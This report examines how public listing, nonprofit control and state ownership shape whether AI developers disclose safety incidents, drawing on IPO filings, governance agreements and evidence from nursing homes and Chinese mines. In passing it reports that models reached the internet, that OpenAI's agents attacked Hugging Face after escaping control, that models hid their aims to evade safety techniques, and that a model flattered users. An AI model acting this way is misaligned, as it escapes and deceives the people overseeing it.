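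Anthropic's free blog posts about safety are much more specific than the passages quoted here, and a reader who wanted to know how safe Claude was would have learned more from them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that the company had searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and that Claude had then reviewed 9.2 million of them. These figures help an outsider judge how likely the company is to have missed something.

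### What was new

The newest information in the filing was financial. Of the ten main points Mowshowitz took from it, four were about money and none was a previously unknown incident. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, for example, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Private developers can keep such figures private. The figures bear on safety because a company with commitments that large has to keep selling new models to pay for them.

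Some of the risk factors also go further than a safety post would. Nolan reports a warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". This is a serious admission for a company that sells itself on safety. It matters more because the core business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

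Most incidents would cost little relative to Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year at that rate, so an accident costing $200 million would come to 0.3% of annual revenue. That percentage will fall as the company's revenue grows.

### Whether 69,800 words is a lot

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. That length is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

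Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus presents every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. It mentions people relying too heavily on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out the harms to everyone else. He argues that it would suit a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law already requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

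This fairly describes the purpose of a prospectus, and it matches what Allmendinger and colleagues found in the filings of older companies. The examples are less convincing. Chakravorti mentions a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor who relied too much on software and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text. The first two cases did not involve Anthropic's models, and the Kenyan worker was on a project for OpenAI, so Anthropic could reasonably leave all three out of any account of its own conduct. A statement limited to harm from its own products would be shorter and harder to dismiss.

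Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays it down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. The sentence that ABC News quotes supports his reading. In it, Anthropic tells investors that "concerns have been raised", within the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence gives no probability, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a parody in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a company warns more bluntly that its products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

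Nolan, on the other hand, calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever seen from a company going public. Anthropic's disclosures are alarming compared with other prospectuses, but restrained compared with what its own chief executive has said. The second comparison is better for judging what a listing changes, because it measures the company against its own past, so Mowshowitz's reading is more accurate.

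### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX is harder to use as a test because Grok's best-known failures happened in front of X's users, so a prospectus could disclose their legal cost but hardly reveal that they had occurred. The complaint that SpaceX had left out the departure of most of xAI's co-founders suggests that news about the AI business can be left out of a filing that also covers rockets and a social network.

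Zhipu and MiniMax both described well-publicized problems in their Hong Kong prospectuses. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricted its access to American technology. Disney and other film studios had sued MiniMax in September 2025 over videos made with its Hailuo service. Both problems threatened revenue and were public before either company listed. The theory would lead us to expect these disclosures, but they are not evidence that listing reveals hidden accidents.

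### After the listing

Anthropic's shares had traded for 16 days by 5 December 2026. All of its incident reports described here predate the listing, so they can't show how it behaves as a listed company.

The company now has more reason to be cautious. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders $15 billion on paper, enough to make a lawsuit attractive. As Chakravorti points out, the company has told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Publishing some incidents may even be riskier than publishing none, since shareholders can sue over a half-truth, such as reporting four break-ins when the company knows of a fifth, more easily than over silence.

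The most informative sign would be another post like the one about the police tip, covering a minor, embarrassing incident that no outsider had noticed. If Anthropic keeps publishing such posts within a couple of weeks of finding the incidents, listing has not made it noticeably more secretive. If the posts stop, the reason will be harder to work out, because the company may have fewer incidents to report. In October it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

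OpenAI could serve as a comparison while it remains private. If Anthropic's disclosure lag grew over the next year and OpenAI's did not, listing would be a more likely cause than an industry-wide change. OpenAI has said it is waiting to list because some of its plans are probably easier to carry out as a private company. That could mean spending heavily without quarterly scrutiny or keeping bad news to itself. But OpenAI has already submitted a draft filing to the SEC, so its lawyers may be checking its safety posts for statements that shareholders could sue over.

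## Developers controlled by a nonprofit or bound to a mission

OpenAI could stay under a nonprofit's control even if it listed its shares, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic already picks most of its directors. Both arrangements rely on the hope that people who can't profit from hiding bad news will have less reason to hide it. Researchers have tested that idea on nursing homes, hospitals and charities. They found that nonprofits are slightly more candid than for-profit providers but also conceal bad news when their managers benefit.

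### Why a nonprofit might hide less

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the standard argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* in 1980. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but cannot pay it out to the people who run it. This matters most where customers cannot check whether they got what they paid for, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot easily see whether it arrives. An owner who keeps the profits would gain much more from sending less food than a nonprofit's manager would.

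The public cannot see a developer's incident logs either, so the argument should apply to AI. But Hansmann expected the effect to be much weaker at nonprofits that sell services than at those that rely on donations, and AI developers sell services. At OpenAI, the ban on distributing profits applies only to the OpenAI Foundation, which held about a quarter of the company after the 2025 reorganisation. If hiding an incident protected $100 million of the company's value, roughly $75 million would belong to Microsoft, staff and other investors, who can keep their gains.

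A nonprofit also escapes some of the pressure that keeps companies honest, because nobody can buy it and replace its managers if it is badly run, and few analysts follow its results. *Agents Without Principals*, another law article, argues that without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit can become lax and wasteful in ways its patrons never see, and this waste may cost them more than the profits would have.

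*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. One problem is that the managers may also run different risks. Suppose a for-profit manager would gain $100,000 by hiding a fault but expects to lose $120,000 through lawsuits or dismissal. That manager reports the fault. A nonprofit manager who would gain only $30,000, but expects to lose only $20,000 because nobody is watching, hides it.

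### What nursing homes and hospitals report

American nursing homes offer a good test, because investigators can check the homes' reports against hospital bills. When a resident goes into hospital, the home must file an assessment that records any fall. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, matched these assessments with a year of hospital claims. It found 42,236 falls that had caused a major injury and a hospital stay. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them.

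An earlier report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), did the same for agencies that care for patients at home. McKnight's, a trade publication, gives the report's figures by type of owner.

| Share of serious falls left unreported | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes, 2022–23 | 45% | 39% | 33% |
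| Home health agencies, 2020–21 | 56% | 52% | 38% |

Nonprofits left out about two-fifths of falls in one study and half in the other, four to six percentage points less than for-profit providers. These are raw rates, so the difference may not be due to ownership. Nursing homes left out 54% of falls among short-stay residents and 27% among long-stay ones. If short-stay residents accounted for 22 percentage points more of the falls at for-profit homes, that alone would produce the six-point gap. Rates varied far more by location than by ownership, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

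Nursing homes had something to gain by underreporting serious falls. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) grouped 13,179 homes by the share of serious falls they reported. The lowest-reporting group reported 33% and the highest-reporting group 94%. Hospital records showed nearly the same rate of serious falls in both groups, at 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. Yet the government's comparison website showed falls among 2.6% of residents at the lowest-reporting homes and 3.7% at the highest-reporting homes, and gave the lowest-reporting homes a slightly higher quality rating.

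The evidence that nonprofits provide safer care is stronger. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* describes a review of 82 studies. Every statistically significant measure of quality favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in only three. Nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff and 9% fewer pressure ulcers, but regulators did not find significantly fewer deficiencies there.

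Care homes may under-report pressure ulcers, but deaths are much harder to hide. According to *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, residents of for-profit homes in Australian cities had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit ones, but were no more likely to make an unplanned hospital visit.

Hospital staff's views of their managers show a similar difference. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. Nurses at for-profit hospitals were also more likely to doubt that managers would resolve safety concerns. Staff who expect managers to do nothing have less reason to report a problem.

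A nonprofit home can have fewer accidents than a for-profit home and report a larger share of them, yet publish about the same total. If the for-profit home reports 55 of its 100 accidents, a nonprofit with 9% fewer accidents that reports 61% of them will also show about 55.

### Charities that hide their costs

Donors dislike charities that spend heavily on fundraising, so a charity looks better if it reports low fundraising costs. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* covers research on American nonprofits that received at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000. Of these, 37% reported no fundraising costs. Even among those raising $5 million or more, over 18% reported none.

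*Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that at least some of these zeros were false. Charities were more likely to misreport when their managers had more to gain, as measured by how reported expenses affected managers' pay and the donations received. Charities that used an outside accountant were less likely to misreport, and a change in the accounting rules also reduced misreporting.

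*Misreporting Fundraising* checked charities' federal filings more directly, by comparing them with separate reports on their telemarketing campaigns that state regulators had collected. By a conservative count, 74% of the filings failed to report telemarketing expenses properly, though some of this was probably due to poor accounting rather than intent to mislead.

These studies show that a ban on distributing profits does not remove the motive to hide bad news when managers' pay or the next donation depends on good news. None of them compared charities with companies, so they do not show that charities are worse. An AI developer's managers can also have a motive to hide bad news if they own shares or need to raise more money, whoever chooses the board.

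### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release its business from nonprofit control. The business would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan.

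Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission or sell itself. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out similar conditions.

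| Who receives the information | What OpenAI promised | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the safety committee | Whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they receive | No fixed dates |
| California's attorney general | Notice of a change of control, a new mission or weaker powers for the Foundation | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| California's attorney general | Notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance |
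| California's attorney general | Meetings with senior company staff and with a Foundation committee | Quarterly and twice a year |
| Delaware's attorney general | Notice of significant changes in governance | In advance |
| The public | A report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |

None of these promises mentions safety incidents. OpenAI also promised California "timely information about its operations", which could cover an incident, but the two sides jointly set the agenda for each meeting.

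The meetings apparently did not give California enough information. California opened an investigation and served a subpoena after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

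Critics also doubt that the Foundation is independent enough to use its powers. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business.

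### OpenAI's record before 2026

The nonprofit tried to assert its control once, on 17 November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to his return. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left. The episode started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

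Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not stem from concerns about product safety. Both accounts can be true, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them have a serious problem even if every product is safe.

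According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Nobody mentioned this at a later six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors. An employee told one of the directors about it in the hallway as the director was leaving.

Informing a developer's board does not always lead to informing the public. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. *The New York Times* first reported the breach in July 2024, about 15 months later. This was a security breach rather than a safety incident, but the directors knew about it and did not make it public,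 even though they had a duty to humanity.

OpenAI had also made it costly for former staff to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. OpenAI withdrew the terms within days and told former employees it would not enforce them. Altman said he had not known about the threat to their shares, in which case he probably did not tell the board about it.

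Since February 2024 OpenAI has regularly published useful threat reports, but they describe other people's bad behaviour and show the company catching it. OpenAI was also open about withdrawing a version of GPT-4o in 2025 that flattered users too much, though users had already noticed the flattery.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's nonprofit control had therefore made no visible difference on this point. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for handling AI safety incidents. OpenAI's record up to then gives little support to the prediction that nonprofit-controlled developers will voluntarily disclose more near misses, although outsiders cannot know how many near misses it had.

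### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's charter requires less of its directors than OpenAI's does. Even on safety questions, Anthropic's directors weigh shareholders' interests alongside the company's purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Yet Anthropic published near misses, such as the false police tip, that probably nobody else would have traced to it, and OpenAI has no comparable record from before 2026. A comparison of two companies proves little, but the wording of their charters does not easily explain the difference.

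The Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the directors it elects. According to the Future of Life Institute, the trust had five members before the listing, who chose their own successors in consultation with the company. The trust also had a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Like OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, this right covered corporate changes and did not specifically cover accidents.

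The trust's power has limits. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of most other votes, and Anthropic also created a class of shares for its other employees that votes only on a few questions. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and sees the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. On that reading, the trust could probably win an ordinary board vote to publish something the founders wanted to keep private, but might lose a prolonged dispute.

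### What a benefit corporation must report

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about how well the company has done, and an overall assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, and the law does not mention incidents. Even if a company chose to include them, an accident just after one statement might go unreported for nearly two years.

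Listing changes this in practice, because a document sent to every shareholder of a public company will not stay private. Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. A shareholder normally needs at least 2% of the shares to sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, but at a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion. People harmed by an incident still can't sue under this law unless they own shares.

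OpenAI's for-profit company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. It promised California that it would publish a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Nevada requires annual reports from its benefit corporations but lets them leave out proprietary information, which could easily include an account of a model's failure. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly stopped being one in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI still claimed the status in court a year later.

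### A board can publish only what it hears

A mission-bound board can order managers to disclose an incident only if it knows about it. Suppose a developer detects half of its incidents and managers tell the board about 40% of those. A board that publishes everything it hears reveals 20% of all incidents. A less committed board that hears about every detected incident and publishes half of them reveals 25%. A board's right to information can therefore matter more than the charter, although the 2023 hack shows that the board must also be willing to act on what it knows.

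Kolter has the right to receive the safety information that goes to the company's directors, so managers can keep from him anything they keep from the directors. Managers also cannot pass on what they have missed. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The Foundation could get round this by insisting that its own engineers search the company's logs. OpenAI's memorandum with California entitles the Foundation to the company's staff, models and research when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The memorandum has no clause obliging the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff, although *OpenAI Report Card* argues that the Foundation has this obligation. However, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also help to run the company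 they would be investigating.

Supporters of mission-driven developers can reply that staff will speak up even if managers don't. People who joined to make AI safe have a reason to talk when they think it is unsafe, and the OpenAI employee in the hallway did so. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, helped organise the letters asking the attorneys general to block the company's restructuring, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, 11 of whom had worked at OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

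This is a good argument, but in November 2023 the same workforce sided with Altman against the board that had complained about his candour. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Many believed the board had acted recklessly and had not explained itself. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A sense of mission can even encourage silence, if staff think bad news about their employer will help a less careful rival.

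The 2024 letter proposed that developers let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, without going through managers. With such a channel, and legal protection for those who use it, OpenAI's directors would not have had to rely on a chance meeting in a hallway to learn about the test in India.

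## State-owned developers

A government that owns an AI developer may also be responsible for investigating its accidents. Its officials then have two reasons to keep quiet about an accident: it embarrasses a company they are responsible for, and it may hurt their chances of promotion. A state-owned developer might therefore tell its government about an incident within hours but never tell the public.

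Most of the evidence on these incentives comes from industrial accidents in Chinese mines, factories and building sites, where researchers can count deaths. Much of it concerns politically connected companies rather than state-owned ones.

### Why an inspector may prefer not to look

China's coal ministry was once responsible for both raising output and keeping miners safe. In 2001 the government moved workplace safety to a separate national agency. But Fisman and Wang (2015) explain in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* that local safety boards did most of the enforcement, and these boards may rely on local officials whose careers depend on economic growth.

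Their model describes an inspector's choice. Inspecting a company has a cost, a, which is higher if the company has powerful friends. Not inspecting is also risky, because a fatal accident would damage the inspector's career by an amount D. Let r be the chance that the company is cutting corners on safety, and p the chance in each of two periods that cutting corners kills someone. After a death the company has to behave, so the chance of a fatal accident across both periods is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). The inspector should inspect when:

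r × p(2 − p) × D > a

Suppose p is 10% and D is 100. Even if the company is certainly cutting corners, the expected damage to the inspector's career from not inspecting it is only 19. If the inspector loses 5 by inspecting an ordinary company, they will visit once the chance that it is cutting corners passes 26%. They will never visit a company if inspecting it loses them 30, because that is more than 19.

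A government can change this by imposing harsher career penalties on officials for accidents. If D doubles to 200, the expected damage rises to 38, and inspecting the powerful company becomes worthwhile once the chance that it is cutting corners passes 79%. But if officials can hide half of all deaths from their superiors, the expected damage falls back to 19 and the inspections stop. Harsher penalties therefore help only if someone above the inspector has an independent count of the accidents.

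### Deaths at well-connected companies

Fisman and Wang tested the idea on listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. Their data covered 1,475 company-years between 2008 and 2013, with 1,332 deaths. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had held a government post ranked at least as high as vice-mayor of the company's city.

Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. The rate at connected companies was still about three times as high after adjusting for industry, size and the government's stake. The difference also appeared within individual companies as connected executives came and went, so permanently dangerous lines of work do not fully explain it. Companies choose their executives, though, and Fisman and Wang do not claim to have proved a cause.

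The connections seem to have helped companies before accidents rather than after them. Among companies that had connected executives in only some years, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6% of the unconnected years without a death and in none of the connected years without a death, though this gap could be due to chance. In years when someone died, the rate was about 16% with or without connections. A state-owned AI developer might similarly face light supervision until it has a serious accident.

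The study also contains unusually clear evidence about disclosure. In 2008 China began enforcing rules that required companies to report workplace deaths to the safety agency's local branches, which were supposed to make them public. The share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold that year. If about as many companies had deaths in 2007 as in 2008, at least seven in eight of the companies with deaths in 2007 kept them out of the record.

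This supports the argument that a government can make companies disclose by ordering them to, but the companies were still slow to do it. In most of the cases Fisman and Wang could date, neither the company nor the newspapers they searched reported the deaths when they happened. In the 30 trading days after the deaths, connected companies' shares fell about 8% more than other companies', which suggests that investors found out gradually.

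### Targets and the numbers officials report

From 2004, China's central government gave each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year. Some provinces also passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials who missed their targets from promotion. After these rules took effect, death rates fell by 86% at connected companies and 30% at other companies. Deaths were already falling across the country, but the much larger drop at connected companies fits the model, in which those companies had previously escaped inspection.

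The same two economists later gave a reason to be careful with such figures. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), they compared the deaths each province reported with its ceiling. If officials in a province with a ceiling of 100 reported honestly, chance would put the total at 101 or 102 about as often as at 98 or 99. Fisman and Wang instead found many reported totals just below the ceiling and sharply fewer just above it. Preventing accidents would lower totals overall, but it would not produce a sharp drop right at the ceiling, where officials' careers begin to suffer.

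Some officials probably did both. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing such incentives should expect inspectors both to make workplaces safer and to manipulate the measures of their own performance. An AI ministry that promoted its officials for a low number of incidents would run the same risk. That number would be easier to manipulate than a count of deaths, because a near miss may leave only a few lines in a log.

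State ownership alone cannot explain everything in these records. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) studies China's key state coal mines from 1995 to 2005, a period when ownership stayed roughly constant but the level of government in charge changed. The central government handed the mines to the provinces in March 1998 and took back control of safety in February 2001.

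Coal mine death rates rose while the provinces were in charge. During those years, they were about twice as high where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province. Jia and Nie assume that a native could more easily make illegal deals with mine managers, because such deals depend on trust. If colluding officials also hid some deaths, the true difference was larger. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), reports the same pattern but describes the link with decentralisation as a correlation.

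In July 2001 a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County, in southern China, and local officials helped the mine's owner hide the disaster from the public and the central government. It later emerged that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $410,000) in bribes over the previous two years. The case shows that the central government does not always know what local state bodies know. A city that funds an AI laboratory may likewise prefer that Beijing not hear about an accident there.

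Jia and Nie also found lower death rates in provinces that published more newspapers per person, even though the state owns the Chinese press. They call this finding very preliminary. One plausible explanation is that newspapers let the central government monitor its local officials.

### Waiting until after the congress

Political events also affect when companies release bad news. In *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information*, Piotroski, Wong and Zhang (2015) studied the share prices of listed Chinese companies around national congresses of the Communist Party and promotions of senior provincial politicians. If a company hides bad news and then releases it all at once, its share price will drop suddenly.

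Sudden drops became rarer before these events and more common afterwards. The effect was strongest in the three months before them and at companies with closer political ties. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the affected companies. The study shows that politics can delay bad news, but it does not isolate the effect of state ownership, because the sample covered companies operating in the politicians' provinces regardless of who owned them.

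*Protecting the Giant Pandas*, a study of Chinese newspapers, found that censors restricted stories about insiders siphoning money out of state-owned enterprises, large employers and large taxpayers. A private company can therefore get the same protection if it employs enough people or pays enough tax.

The next party congress is due in 2027. If AI developers follow the same pattern, incidents from the middle of that year will take longer than usual to become public, and several may come out together in the months after the congress.

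### State ownership with a free press

All the evidence so far comes from a country where the government controls the newspapers, so it cannot separate the effects of state ownership from those of censorship. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company that the US government has owned since 1933, helps to separate them.

In December 2008 a dike failed at TVA's Kingston power station and released about 5.4 million cubic yards of coal ash over about 300 acres. TVA first estimated the spill at 1.7 million cubic yards, then tripled that figure within days. The spill was too large to hide, but TVA had more control over how it was explained. In 2009 TVA's inspector general, an internal auditor who does not answer to its managers, reported that the managers had chosen to give the public only the facts that supported TVA's defence against lawsuits.

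TVA's managers behaved much as managers at a private utility might have, but a public official had the power to investigate them and publish the result. Americans can also request TVA's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Congress requires the company to file reports with the SEC even though it has no public shareholders. A separate federal agency regulates TVA's reactors, and in 2020 it proposed fining TVA $903,471 over a reactor restart five years earlier, partly because TVA had given the agency inaccurate information. A government can evidently punish its own company if separate parts of the government own and regulate it.

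Wider American evidence is mixed. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules. Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones for breaking clean-air law. But government-owned nursing homes left a smaller share of serious falls unreported than for-profit or nonprofit ones. Nursing homes have no share price to protect, and a single home rarely has much influence over a federal inspector.

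Supporters of public ownership therefore have a good argument in countries where auditors, courts and journalists are independent of the developers' managers. The prediction that state-owned developers will disclose least to the public should be limited to countries without that independence.

### The Gulf and Chinese developers

In May 2024 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to be open about how they applied them, unless this would increase the risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted parties, including their home governments. For most signatories, this gives an outsider a chance to check the company's judgement, but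 TII's home government owns it and so is not an outsider.

Another signatory, G42, is an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It published its framework in early 2025. That year METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including G42 but not TII.

Ownership and regulation are even closer together in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, chairs Humain. The Saudi Data and AI Authority originally developed ALLaM, Humain's main Arabic model, and also enforces the country's data protection law. Organisations must report potentially harmful leaks of personal data to it within 72 hours. If ALLaM had leaked users' data while the authority was running it, the authority would have had to report the leak to itself.

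China's state-backed laboratories have published work on AI risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, released a risk framework written with the consultancy Concordia AI, along with results from testing many companies' models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and copying themselves. Some private American developers have published less. But tests of many companies' models spread any embarrassment across the industry, whereas Anthropic's account of the false police tip concerned its own model.

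Silence from these developers is also hard to interpret. Their models are less capable than the best American ones and may have caused fewer serious incidents. Many of the models are free to download, and a developer has no logs of what a model does on someone else's computer. TII might never hear about an accident involving a copy of Falcon unless the person running it reported it.

The Gulf developers need to win foreign customers, so they should be under more pressure to be open than Chinese developers that sell mostly at home. Laws in California and the EU may also apply to some foreign developers.

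A state-owned developer in a country with a free press would provide a better test of how ownership affects disclosure. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. The project is small-scale research, but an accident involving Apertus would show how a public developer responds when journalists can ask questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models rather than selling them, reported an incident in its own tests in 2026.

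### What Chinese companies must report

China's deadlines for reporting security incidents are among the shortest in the world. Since 1 November 2025 they have applied to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one, regardless of who owns the operator. The deadlines start when the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

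| Who had the incident | Whom it must tell | Deadline | Deadline for passing the worst cases to the national regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The department that oversees them, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes later |
| Central government departments and bodies directly under them | Their own department's cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour later |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace regulator | 4 hours | 1 hour later |

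At a private company such as DeepSeek, a serious incident should reach the national regulator within five hours. An AI institute directly under a central ministry has a shorter deadline, but it reports to its ministry first, and the ministry has to pass on only the most serious cases. The rest can stay within the ministry, which is itself responsible for the institute.

The duty begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The thresholds do not depend on company size. For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, a $700,000 loss is about 0.0002% of that revenue, far too little to interest investors on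 its own. The Chinese rule would therefore cover many incidents that American securities law lets large companies leave undisclosed.

But the rule does not require anyone to tell the public. The regulator explains in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025) that prompt reports help stop the damage from spreading and prevent harmful effects on society. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate procedures. A different law, on personal information, requires companies to tell people whose data has leaked, unless the company has prevented any harm.

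Many AI incidents would fall outside the rule, which covers only events that damage networks, systems or data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. If a model broke into a hospital's network and copied two million patients' records, the hospital would clearly have to report it, but it is less certain that the model's developer would. If the model got into the network but didn't copy or change anything, probably neither would have to report it.

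The rule encourages operators to report incidents to the government early but does not change their incentives to tell the public. According to Mayer Brown, operators that cause serious harm by reporting late, falsely or not at all face heavier penalties, while those that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may get a lighter penalty or none.

Chinese companies can also be penalized for reporting a flaw to others without promptly telling the government. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as was normal practice among security researchers. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because it had not promptly informed the ministry as well.

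### The promised AI law

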